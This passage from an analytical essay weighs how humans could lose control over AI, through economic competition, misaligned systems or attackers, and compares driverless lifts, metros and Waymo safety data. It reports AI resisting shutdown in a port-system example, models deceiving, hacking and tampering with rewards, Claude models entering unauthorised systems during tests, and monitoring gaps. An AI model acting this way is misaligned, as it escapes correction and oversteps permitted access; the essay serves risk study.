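*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a form of corporation for AI agents, answers that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue but doubt that they would decide much. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing laws meant, and citizens could no longer back up their votes by withholding work or taxes. This explains how votes could lose force but doesn't establish that they would. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate a lot and still keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions able to change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to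 explain how all of these safeguards would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people would be tempted to give them up, and list the point of no return among the questions that still need research.

Firms also need customers, and so far the final customers have been people. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that most people can buy things only because they earn wages. If wages collapse, firms will move to where the money is, which may be in building data centres and supplying other automated firms. But those firms have owners, who can spend the profits they receive or pay taxes on them. Lost wages alone would therefore concentrate buying power among fewer people. Human demand would dwindle altogether only if owners also lost their claim on the profits, or fell steadily behind competitors that spend nothing on people.

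How quickly firms that keep people in charge would fall behind depends on how much human involvement slows their growth. Suppose a group of firms grows by reinvesting its profits, and one firm spends 5% of its profits on keeping people in charge. By the time its rivals have grown 1,000-fold, it will have grown about 708-fold (1,000 to the power 0.95) and will still be 71% as large as they are. If human approval instead slows decisions so much that the firm grows at half its rivals' rate, it will have grown only 32-fold and will be about 3% as large. A firm can survive for a very long time in the first case, but soon becomes insignificant in the second. Where firms sell identical goods at thin margins, adding even 5% to total costs could put a firm out of business. Competition should therefore remove people fastest in businesses like high-speed trading, and much more slowly where buyers will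 wait or will pay for a person's judgement. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues write as though the penalty were large almost everywhere, but they don't estimate it.

### Warnings, treaties and resistance

If AI systems become as capable as the argument requires, they should also be able to warn people about what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, and their possible remedies include AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. Mowshowitz thinks that asking a well-aligned AI for a solution could work, as long as people haven't already taken irreversible steps. A warning would do little for the steel mill's directors, who already understand their position and still cannot slow down alone. It would help governments more, because they can bind every firm in their territory at once.

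Governments have coordinated to limit technologies before. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But industry had affordable substitutes for many of those chemicals, whereas a country that limits AI might give up much of its growth. Kulveit and colleagues expect the temptation to evade such limits to grow with the value at stake, so they regard the limits mostly as stopgaps. Delay would make agreement harder. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers, after which almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back. But the leading AI companies are concentrated in a few countries, so only those countries would need to sign an early agreement. Governments seem to have a reasonable chance of coordinating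 before the economy depends on these systems, but a poor chance afterwards.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account is too passive because it includes only feedback that speeds up the loss and leaves out the conflict and organised opposition that would slow it. People also act on what they expect. Just as a rumour can start a run that ruins a sound bank, fear of AI could bring strikes or bans before the machines arrive. The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to push back and argue that these can backfire. Still, they show only that resistance would meet obstacles, as every successful political movement has. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, since it includes major social conflict and sudden reversals. Resistance should be strongest early on, when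 the danger is hardest to see, because the people most able to resist are those whose work an economy still needs.

### What would show that the loss is spreading

Researchers could test the claim that competition spreads the loss of human control from one firm to a whole economy. If it is right, firms that keep human approval should lose business to similar firms that drop it, and the gap should widen as their suppliers and customers automate. Training for the affected jobs should shrink across an industry, even at firms that still employ people. Countries that require human oversight should lose investment and then relax their rules. The claim would look weaker if closely supervised firms kept their customers, if buyers or insurers paid extra for supervision, or if strict countries prospered without relaxing their rules. A fall in the number of supervisors would be weak evidence, because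 some of those jobs may have served no useful purpose.

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gathers public statistics on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, energy for computing and changes in employment. Such figures can show that machines are doing more, but the study doesn't estimate AI's effects, and a country with many robots may still be firmly under human control.

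A more direct measure appears in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026), which scores the autonomy of an infrastructure system as

AIx = (*D* + *E* + *R* + *M*) / 4.

*D* is the share of operational decisions that go ahead without a human override. The other terms measure how far the system carries out its own decisions (*E*), responds in real time (*R*) and modifies itself (*M*), and each runs from 0 to 1. A power grid that scored 1 on everything except self-modification would get 0.75. The problem with *D* is that it treats a decision the same whether operators left it alone because they checked it and agreed, because they had stopped looking, or because they no longer knew how to judge it. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment,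 and suggests studies that follow the same systems over time.

Employment figures could fail to show the early stages of this loss at all. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects human values less than the work of people alone, important work could drift away from what people want while people still have jobs. For example, an engineer who signs whatever the assistant drafts is still paid a salary, which the national accounts will record as human labour.

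## The view that losing control takes someone or something that wants it

Some researchers doubt that cost-cutting alone could permanently remove human control, because people can close an accidental gap in control once they notice it. They expect a lasting loss only if a person or an AI system works to stop people from regaining it, since such an opponent can hide and respond to each repair. An AI system can do this without feelings or consciousness if it chooses actions that lead towards some outcome and tries others when those fail.

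Few writers say outright that intent is necessary. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, comes closest in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). His team studied how AI might use nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change to wipe out humanity, and concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help, hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer adds that developers might build such a system without meaning to.

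Vermeer's team asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and extinction is much harder to bring about than loss of control. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI system in control would have no need to hurry, since people would probably never regain control. If so, the decisive step is losing control, and the team did not test whether that requires intent.

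### Why an opponent is harder to deal with than a fault

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, expects AI safety to develop as aviation safety did. When metal fatigue brings down an aircraft, regulators require engine inspections, and that cause of crashes goes away. The blogger Scott Alexander replies with a story in which Decker becomes a slave to slow-witted demons. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts until he stops making either, and then they plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. To the demons, the training appears to have worked, but a captive, unlike metal fatigue, can learn which behaviour brings on an inspection.

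An opponent also undermines the usual reason for having several checks. Suppose two inspectors each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are independent. A random fault gets past both one time in 100. A saboteur who knows where both inspectors are weak can put every fault there, so the one-in-100 figure no longer applies.

By a rough calculation, if staff have a 30% chance each year of finding and closing an accidental gap, only about 3% of such gaps will last ten years. If an opponent can cut that chance to 3%, about 74% will.

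The weak point in this argument is the 30% figure. Managers at the invented chemical plant learned almost nothing from ten quiet years, so their yearly chance of discovering their mistake might be close to 3% rather than 30%, even with no opponent. And even though the directors of the automated steel mill knew exactly what they had given up, they couldn't afford to restore it.

Defenders of the intent view have a good answer to the first case. An accidental gap either does little harm or eventually causes an accident that draws attention to it. After *Challenger*, nothing worked against the repairs to the shuttle's boosters. A dangerous gap can go unnoticed for long only if it concerns very rare events or somebody is hiding it. The steel mill is harder for them to explain because the obstacle to repair is cost. They have to assume that a government or a group of firms would eventually pay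 for it.

### A system that protects its own goal

An AI system could become an opponent without anyone giving it a hostile aim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains the main argument for this, called instrumental convergence. According to this argument, a system directed strongly enough at a goal will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

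Suppose training has left an AI system that runs a container port with the sole aim of meeting a yearly target. There is a 10% chance that staff will switch it off first, and otherwise it will succeed, so its chance of success is 90%. Preventing the shutdown would take effort that creates a 1% chance of failure, so interfering would raise its chance of success to 99%. A system that ranks plans only by how likely they are to meet the target will therefore interfere, and it would do the same if the target were for tonnes of ore or doses of vaccine.

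Developers could try to make the system value human correction for its own sake. If meeting the target is worth 1, *p* is the chance of shutdown, *k* is the cost of resisting and *w* is the value the system places on staying correctable, it will leave the switch alone when

*w* > *p* − *k*.

At the port, *w* has to be more than 0.09. Developers cannot measure *w* directly in a trained system, so they have to infer it from behaviour. But a system with a low *w* may still behave well whenever resisting has serious drawbacks or is likely to fail.

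The argument shows what would be useful to a system that plans towards an outcome, but it doesn't establish that training produces such systems or that they plan far enough ahead for the off switch to matter. For example, staying on would be of little use to a program that answers one question and stops.

### What AI systems have done so far

Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence that such systems exist. They examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control, and scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered the whole property and had findings likely to hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading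 it as a probability.

The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, with seven assessments, though the models may have been reproducing patterns that artificial prompts elicited. Two studies agreed on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. In rare cases, the models went on to tamper with the reward itself. The evidence for agency, self-preservation, persuasion and goal misgeneralisation (carrying a wrong goal into new situations) came from few studies or narrow experiments. Two studies of whether models can copy themselves had conflicting results. The evidence for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation) was slightly negative on balance.

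No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties, because the experiments would be too risky. They also picked studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so the evidence they judged weak probably leans towards alarm. On the other hand, the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The finding on situational awareness already looks doubtful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

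More recent incidents took place outside the laboratory by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four, a January case that staff found only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

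These cases support both sides. To complete an assigned task, the models went into systems they had no right to enter, which is the kind of behaviour the intent view predicts. But they had no evident aim of escaping anyone's control, and they got out because people had set up the tests wrongly and nobody caught the error in time.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" (ITmedia, 2026). In one controlled test, its Mythos 5 model shut down an agent it was competing with. The company still argued that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent less pervasive misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

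In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

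METR's reasoning is less reassuring than its conclusion. If the models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, this reason for considering them safe will weaken as developers make them more capable.

Other researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David "Davidad" Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Models learn much about human values from human writing, and developers have been able to correct their mistakes from one model to the next. These are reasons to worry less about misaligned AI, but they don't reduce the danger from human attackers. Dalrymple changed his mind in January 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents described above.

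Another finding suggests that AI failures may look more like ordinary accidents. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers separated consistent errors from scattered ones. In statistics, average squared error is the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model has high bias if it always makes the same mistake, and high variance if it gives a different wrong answer each time. The researchers found that variance accounted for more of the error as tasks got harder, and predicted that advanced AI would sometimes cause industrial accidents but would less often pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, misaligned AI is less likely to cause a lasting loss of control, and scattered errors would also do less to stop people from regaining it. Kinne objects that the method needs questions with known answers, so it can't assess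 the open-ended work that organisations use AI for. A model could also vary a great deal in how it solves a problem while still working steadily towards one result.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to take control, partly because companies may have trained their models to do well on the tests meant to reveal it. The evidence so far shows systems that sometimes exceed their authority to finish a task, but none that has kept up an effort to take control from people. Current methods might not reveal such an effort by a very capable system.

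### Attackers and shared software

A hostile aim can come from an attacker rather than from the machine itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) says there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but predicts that governments, criminals and others will do great damage with them. The article is by two writers who say they have no special knowledge of AI.

RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots, including driverless cars and drones, could be one software update away from serving an enemy. An attacker might exploit a flaw common to many machines and give them instructions they would carry out intelligently. The worst cases assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and robots that can move around, handle objects and run AGI on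 board.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Threats to leaders, staff and their families | A sustained campaign | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |
| Organised group | Threats to rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

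The table sorts possibilities without giving their probabilities. In Vermeer and colleagues' main example, hijacked machines attack fuel storage around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues name a hostile state and a misaligned AGI system as possible attackers.

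Shared software makes successful attacks rarer but larger. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one design. If a country's robots are divided equally among 100 unrelated designs, attackers will take over about 1% of the robots in an average year. If all the robots use the same design, nothing will happen in most years, but about once a century attackers will take over every robot at once. The average is the same, but police and repair crews can cope with losing 1% of the robots and perhaps not with losing all of them. Buying a single design is usually cheaper, so cost pressure pushes firms towards the more dangerous arrangement even if none of them removes a human check.

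Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots accept software updates only while parked and wired to an authorised charging station, and that authorised people have a secure way to direct them. They would also give each robot only the abilities its job requires, because a hacked vacuum cleaner can do less harm than a hacked humanoid. They admit that nearly every such restriction has an economic cost.

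People still control the machines after a successful hijacking, so it isn't quite a loss of control in the strong sense. The authorities can arrest, deter or bargain with the attacker, and the former owners may be able to cut off the electricity and repairs the robots need. A human attack therefore looks more likely to cause enormous damage for days or weeks than to shut people out permanently, unless the attacker is a state that can hold on to what it has seized. The argument that control could be lost permanently rests mainly on misaligned AI.

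### The pathways compared

The main differences between structural loss and the two intent-driven routes are these:

| | Structural loss | Misaligned AI system | Human attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Many managers, customers and officials, for ordinary reasons | A system pursuing an aim its developers did not intend | A state, a group or an individual |
| Warning signs | Staff cuts, fading skills and longer gaps between inspections | Unauthorised actions in tests or in use, unless the system hides them | Attempted break-ins and known software flaws |
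| Speed | Years or decades | Possibly long preparation, then hours or days | Weeks or months of preparation, then minutes or days |
| Does the system resist correction? | No, but people who profit from it or depend on it may | Yes, if correction threatens its aim | The attacker does, for as long as they have access |
| What stops it | Rebuilding staff, skills and alternatives, often with rules that bind competitors | Containing, shutting down or retraining it before it can prevent this | Secure design, cutting off access, arrest or deterrence |

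Resistance to correction is the main point in favour of the intent view. Uuk and colleagues focus on AI systems that seek power because it is harder to regain control of a system that actively resists than of one that is only unpredictable. Their review leaves out passive loss of control, so it isn't evidence that passive loss is less likely or less lasting.

### How cost-cutting can help an opponent

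The pathways lead to the same condition, which Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability. Society reaches it when a capable AI system has, or could get, enough access and authority that a trigger would immediately lead to loss of control. An AI system might cause this state by getting around its limits, but people might also cause it by granting broader permissions because the system is useful or because competitors have done the same.

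Removing human checks also increases the danger from people or AI systems that do want to take control. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from a new institute for robot safety research, observes that an AI system trying to do physical harm today would usually have to persuade a person to act for it. Capable robots would remove that obstacle. If a mine dismisses its recovery crews and dispatchers, an intruder has to deceive fewer people, and the company has fewer who could notice and intervene. Vermeer and colleagues expect the same problem after an attack, when people trained to repair the damage might be scarce because robots had been doing that work.

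Cutting staff can also make an attack harder. Employees can take bribes, steal passwords or sabotage equipment, so each one who leaves is one fewer insider for an attacker to recruit. Whether a cut helps an attacker depends on whether the employee could stop the machines or could only give someone else access to them.

Stix and colleagues go too far when they argue that a state of vulnerability will almost inevitably end in loss of control, because that is true only if safety stops improving. If the yearly chance of a trigger stays at 1%, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 39%, and it approaches certainty over several centuries. But if better engineering halves the yearly chance every five years, the chance that a trigger ever occurs is only about 7.5%.

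Whether structure is a cause or only an amplifier depends on what can act as the trigger. Suppose somebody makes a serious attempt to seize a country's automated freight once every 50 years. If depot staff defeat 99 attempts in 100, the chance of a successful seizure is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the depots cut those staff and only 80 attempts in 100 fail, the chance rises to 1 in 250. Without an attacker the chance is zero in both cases, so structure is an amplifier here. Yet 19 out of every 20 successful seizures after the cuts would have failed with the original staff, so the cuts are a cause in the everyday sense.

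Vermeer and colleagues treat structure mainly as an amplifier, and say a robot's abilities multiply both its usefulness and the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to displace people gradually, treat structure as able to cause a loss of control without an attacker. Critch does too, although the automated companies in his story also have misaligned aims.

Stix and colleagues take a middle position. They think loss of control requires both a state of vulnerability and a malfunction, but the malfunction can be an ordinary fault as well as misalignment. One such fault made early language models respond to a rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". If a fault like that could set off a lasting loss of control, intent would not be necessary. Large fleets of machines are bound to have faults, so the explanation for such a loss would be whatever left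 people unable to recover from one.

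## The view that removing people usually makes machines safer

Many engineers question the assumption, behind the fears described so far, that a person beside a machine makes it safer. People get tired, drunk and distracted, and accident records contain many of their mistakes. In a survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, the US road safety agency NHTSA attributed the last failure before the crash to the driver in 94% of cases. If people cause so many accidents, a firm that removes them should usually make its machines safer, and customers, insurers and courts should punish firms that do it badly.

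The 94% figure exaggerates the benefit of removing drivers because a survey of crashes leaves out the ones that drivers prevented. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* also argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the code, where it can go unnoticed for longer. Machines that already run without drivers provide better evidence. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) counts lifts and automated metro lines among the precedents for driverless cars.

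### Lifts

In the early twentieth century, a lift in an office building needed an attendant to work the speed lever, stop the car level with the floor and close the doors. An attendant who moved off too soon could crush someone in the doorway. Manufacturers mechanised these tasks one by one. In 1854, Elisha Otis had demonstrated a brake that gripped the guide rails if the rope failed. Later lifts had governors, which trip the brake when the car goes too fast, and interlocks, which stop the car from moving with its doors open. Emergency phones let trapped passengers call for help. American engineers published a national safety code in 1921, and states and cities adopted such codes and sent inspectors to enforce them.

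Lift operators kept their jobs for decades after push-button lifts went on sale. In September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, which gave landlords a reason beyond wages to replace the operators. The economist James Bessen later found that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated.

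Cost pressure removed human control from lifts, and few people regret it. CPWR, a US research centre for construction safety, estimated that lifts and escalators killed about 30 people a year in the US, where people take billions of lift journeys. Almost half of those killed were working on or near the equipment. Lifts can be very safe without attendants, but the equipment improved while attendants were being removed, so it is hard to tell whether removing them affected safety. Some human control also remains, because mechanics and inspectors still check lifts and can take a faulty one out of service.

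### Driverless metros

Fully automated metros have run since the 1980s. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) estimated that automation could cut staff by 30% to 70%. The automated lines could run up to 42 trains an hour, and the limited data available suggested very high reliability. Copenhagen's driverless metro usually reports reliability of around 98% or 99%, but operators define reliability differently, so comparisons with crewed lines elsewhere are risky.

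During the pension strikes of December 2019, Paris's two driverless metro lines ran normally while most of the others closed or ran a reduced service. This was more reliable for passengers, but it also meant that drivers had lost the power to stop those lines by striking. Kulveit and colleagues think that workers' ability to refuse helps keep institutions responsive to people.

Like-for-like casualty rates are scarce, but individual accidents show what can go wrong. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train under manual control collided with an automated train on a driverless line, injuring more than 200 people. Engineers can fairly cite that as an argument against human driving. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors.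 A driver would probably have noticed the error at once, but a simple device that compared the train's movement with its commands would probably have detected it just as quickly. The operator brought back manual driving for almost three months while engineers fixed the fault.

Many driverless lines also have platform-edge doors, which keep people off the track. Law, Yip and colleagues (2009) found that after Hong Kong fitted such doors to a metro whose trains had drivers, suicides there fell by about 60%. If a city adds platform doors and removes drivers at the same time, people may therefore credit automation with lives the doors saved.

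### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes much more detailed figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a driver. They had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about three compared with the 58 human drivers would have had.

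The Waymo data in the comparison come from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The comparison counts any crash in which a driverless Waymo car hit something or was hit and anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space. Crashes involving a Waymo car stopped in the road still count. The data for human drivers cover passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, and come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

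| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The percentage reductions depend heavily on the estimated human rate, which varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's rate varies little. The conclusion still seems to hold under less favorable assumptions. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. If human drivers everywhere were as safe as those in Phoenix, Waymo's rate would still be 66% lower.

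The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers discarded duplicate reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, though its overall rate was 4% higher in Austin, where they had little data. They had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

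Waymo's analysis leaves out motorways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It gives no separate result for deaths because 271 million miles are too few for a reliable one. At the recent US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three deaths would be expected if humans drove that distance.

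The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it does not show how Waymo compares with sober professional drivers. Witherite Law Group, a law firm critical of driverless cars, cites a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans that found no safety advantage over New York's taxi and rideshare drivers. But the report compared Waymo's record in other cities with that of drivers in New York, where traffic conditions are different. A fair test would need data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage on the same streets Waymo uses, and Waymo says no suitable public data exist.

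Injury crash counts leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta passed stopped school buses because of a software fault. The company issued a recall, but officials in Austin had reported more incidents after an earlier update. The whole safety record also comes from cars that could ask remote assistants for help, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform without human support.

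### Why a firm might correct its own mistakes

A firm that depends on a machine loses money whenever the machine stops. Suppose a driverless metro line takes $600,000 a day in fares, and a control-room post costs $400,000 a year, as it did at the invented chemical plant. The operator should keep the post if it prevents at least two-thirds of a day's closure a year. The plant's owner had less reason to keep the post because most of the cost of an accident fell on others.

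Accidents can also ruin the firm that causes them. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another driver had hit her. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that a settlement of about $10 million followed, that California fined the company for being less than truthful about the incident, and that General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. This correction took 14 months, and it was possible because it was clear which car had caused the harm and who owned it.

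The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this kind of correction part of a broader argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), from the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to Shin's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect markets to favour safety where people can trace harm to a firm and liability is clear, as in aviation and driverless cars. They give social media as an example of the opposite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

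Insurers could make firms more careful before anyone gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if the law required developers of the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes, insurers would insist on minimum precautions. It also warns that firms struggling to survive take too little care over rare, extreme losses. This weakens the argument that self-interest makes firms careful, because bankruptcy limits what a firm can lose.

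Buyers of safety-critical equipment also tend to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of testing on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the last. They also found that most software for predicting people's behaviour, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, still uses decades-old statistical methods. But caution has limits. In one of their examples, hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis that had performed well in its developer's tests, before anyone discovered that it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

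*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. The group concedes that industry faces more obstacles, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories. Individual workers can't install a driverless train on their own, so slow adoption seems a much better assumption for heavy machinery than for chatbots.

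However, even heavy machinery can spread before its safety record is known. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that markets often reward caution, since careful Waymo has done better than Uber and Tesla. But Tesla has since expanded. According to Understanding Robots, it had about 25 driverless cars in Texas in April 2026 and at least 158 later in the year, with no good data yet on their safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects to judging Waymo by the failures of weaker companies such as Cruise. By the same reasoning, Waymo's success is not evidence that Tesla's cars are safe.

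### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, and they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, which gives firms and governments many chances to intervene. Narayanan, whom O'Reilly quotes, thinks familiar market and regulatory measures can deal with safety.

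Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to go smoothly. The journalist Derek Thompson reports their view that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. They decline to predict what will follow the period they describe, and they accept that AI's social effects are hard to foresee. They also doubt that a person can usefully approve everything an AI system does. They think the person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose business to a less safe competitor. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues fear something very close to this loss of business to less safe competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried because they think people can supervise machines in other ways, such as audits, monitoring and automatic limits.

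Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan conceded more in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. But they say institutions need serious reform and that resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, is the most neglected defence. They also criticise resistance to driverless cars "despite their being safer than humans". Waymo's record supports that safety claim for its own cars on ordinary city streets, but not yet for the whole industry.

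### Average risk and fleet-wide risk

An average injury rate may not reflect the risk of a single fault making every car crash at once. Waymo's total mileage rose from just over 220 million miles in March 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported, to 271 million in June, so its fleet now covers roughly 200 million miles a year. At the rates in the table, the fleet would have about 134 injury crashes a year, compared with 754 for human drivers over the same distance. If a bad software update once every 20 years made all of its roughly 4,000 cars crash on the same morning, each injuring someone, that would add an average of 200 injury crashes a year. The fleet would still have fewer than half as many as human drivers.

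Removing the driver would still make people safer on average, even allowing for an extreme disaster. Such disasters would have to happen about every six and a half years to cancel the benefit. But hospitals that can treat two or three extra casualties a week may not cope with hundreds in an hour, and the public might not accept the cars afterwards.

The crash record also provides very little evidence of how often a fleet-wide disaster might happen. Each mile adds evidence about ordinary crashes, but a fault shared by the whole fleet is one event no matter how many miles the cars drive. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. If fleet-wide disasters happened once every two years on average, which would be far too often, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six years. Engineers have good reasons to think the real rate is much lower, since they can test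 each release and send it to a few cars first. Those reasons come from the company's safety case, the structured argument that a release is safe enough. Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to settle whether a release is safe enough.

Shared software has advantages too. 4brad's *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* points out that a company can learn of one car's mistake immediately and sometimes write a fix within hours. Human drivers can't learn from one another's crashes that quickly. But a rushed fix can introduce a new fault, and the first repair may not be enough, as happened with the cars that passed school buses.

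Lifts are poor evidence about this danger because each has its own brake in its own shaft, so one failure rarely spreads, and a stopped lift is usually safe. A signalling fault can halt a whole metro line, but stopping is usually safe there too. Thousands of cars stopping at once, however, could block ambulances and fire engines.

### Whether the safeguards support the view

Lifts and metros became safe without operators partly because engineers added brakes, interlocks and platform doors, and public authorities enforced codes. Critics can therefore say that these cases show the value of safeguards and regulation, but not what happens when a firm removes a person just to save money.

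People who favour automation answer that their view predicts these safeguards. Landlords wanted lifts without having to pay operators, but they could not have filled their buildings if tenants were afraid of the lifts, and voters would not have tolerated regular deaths. Drug companies face similar pressures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety, because they face approval processes, lawsuits and customers who prefer proven medicines.

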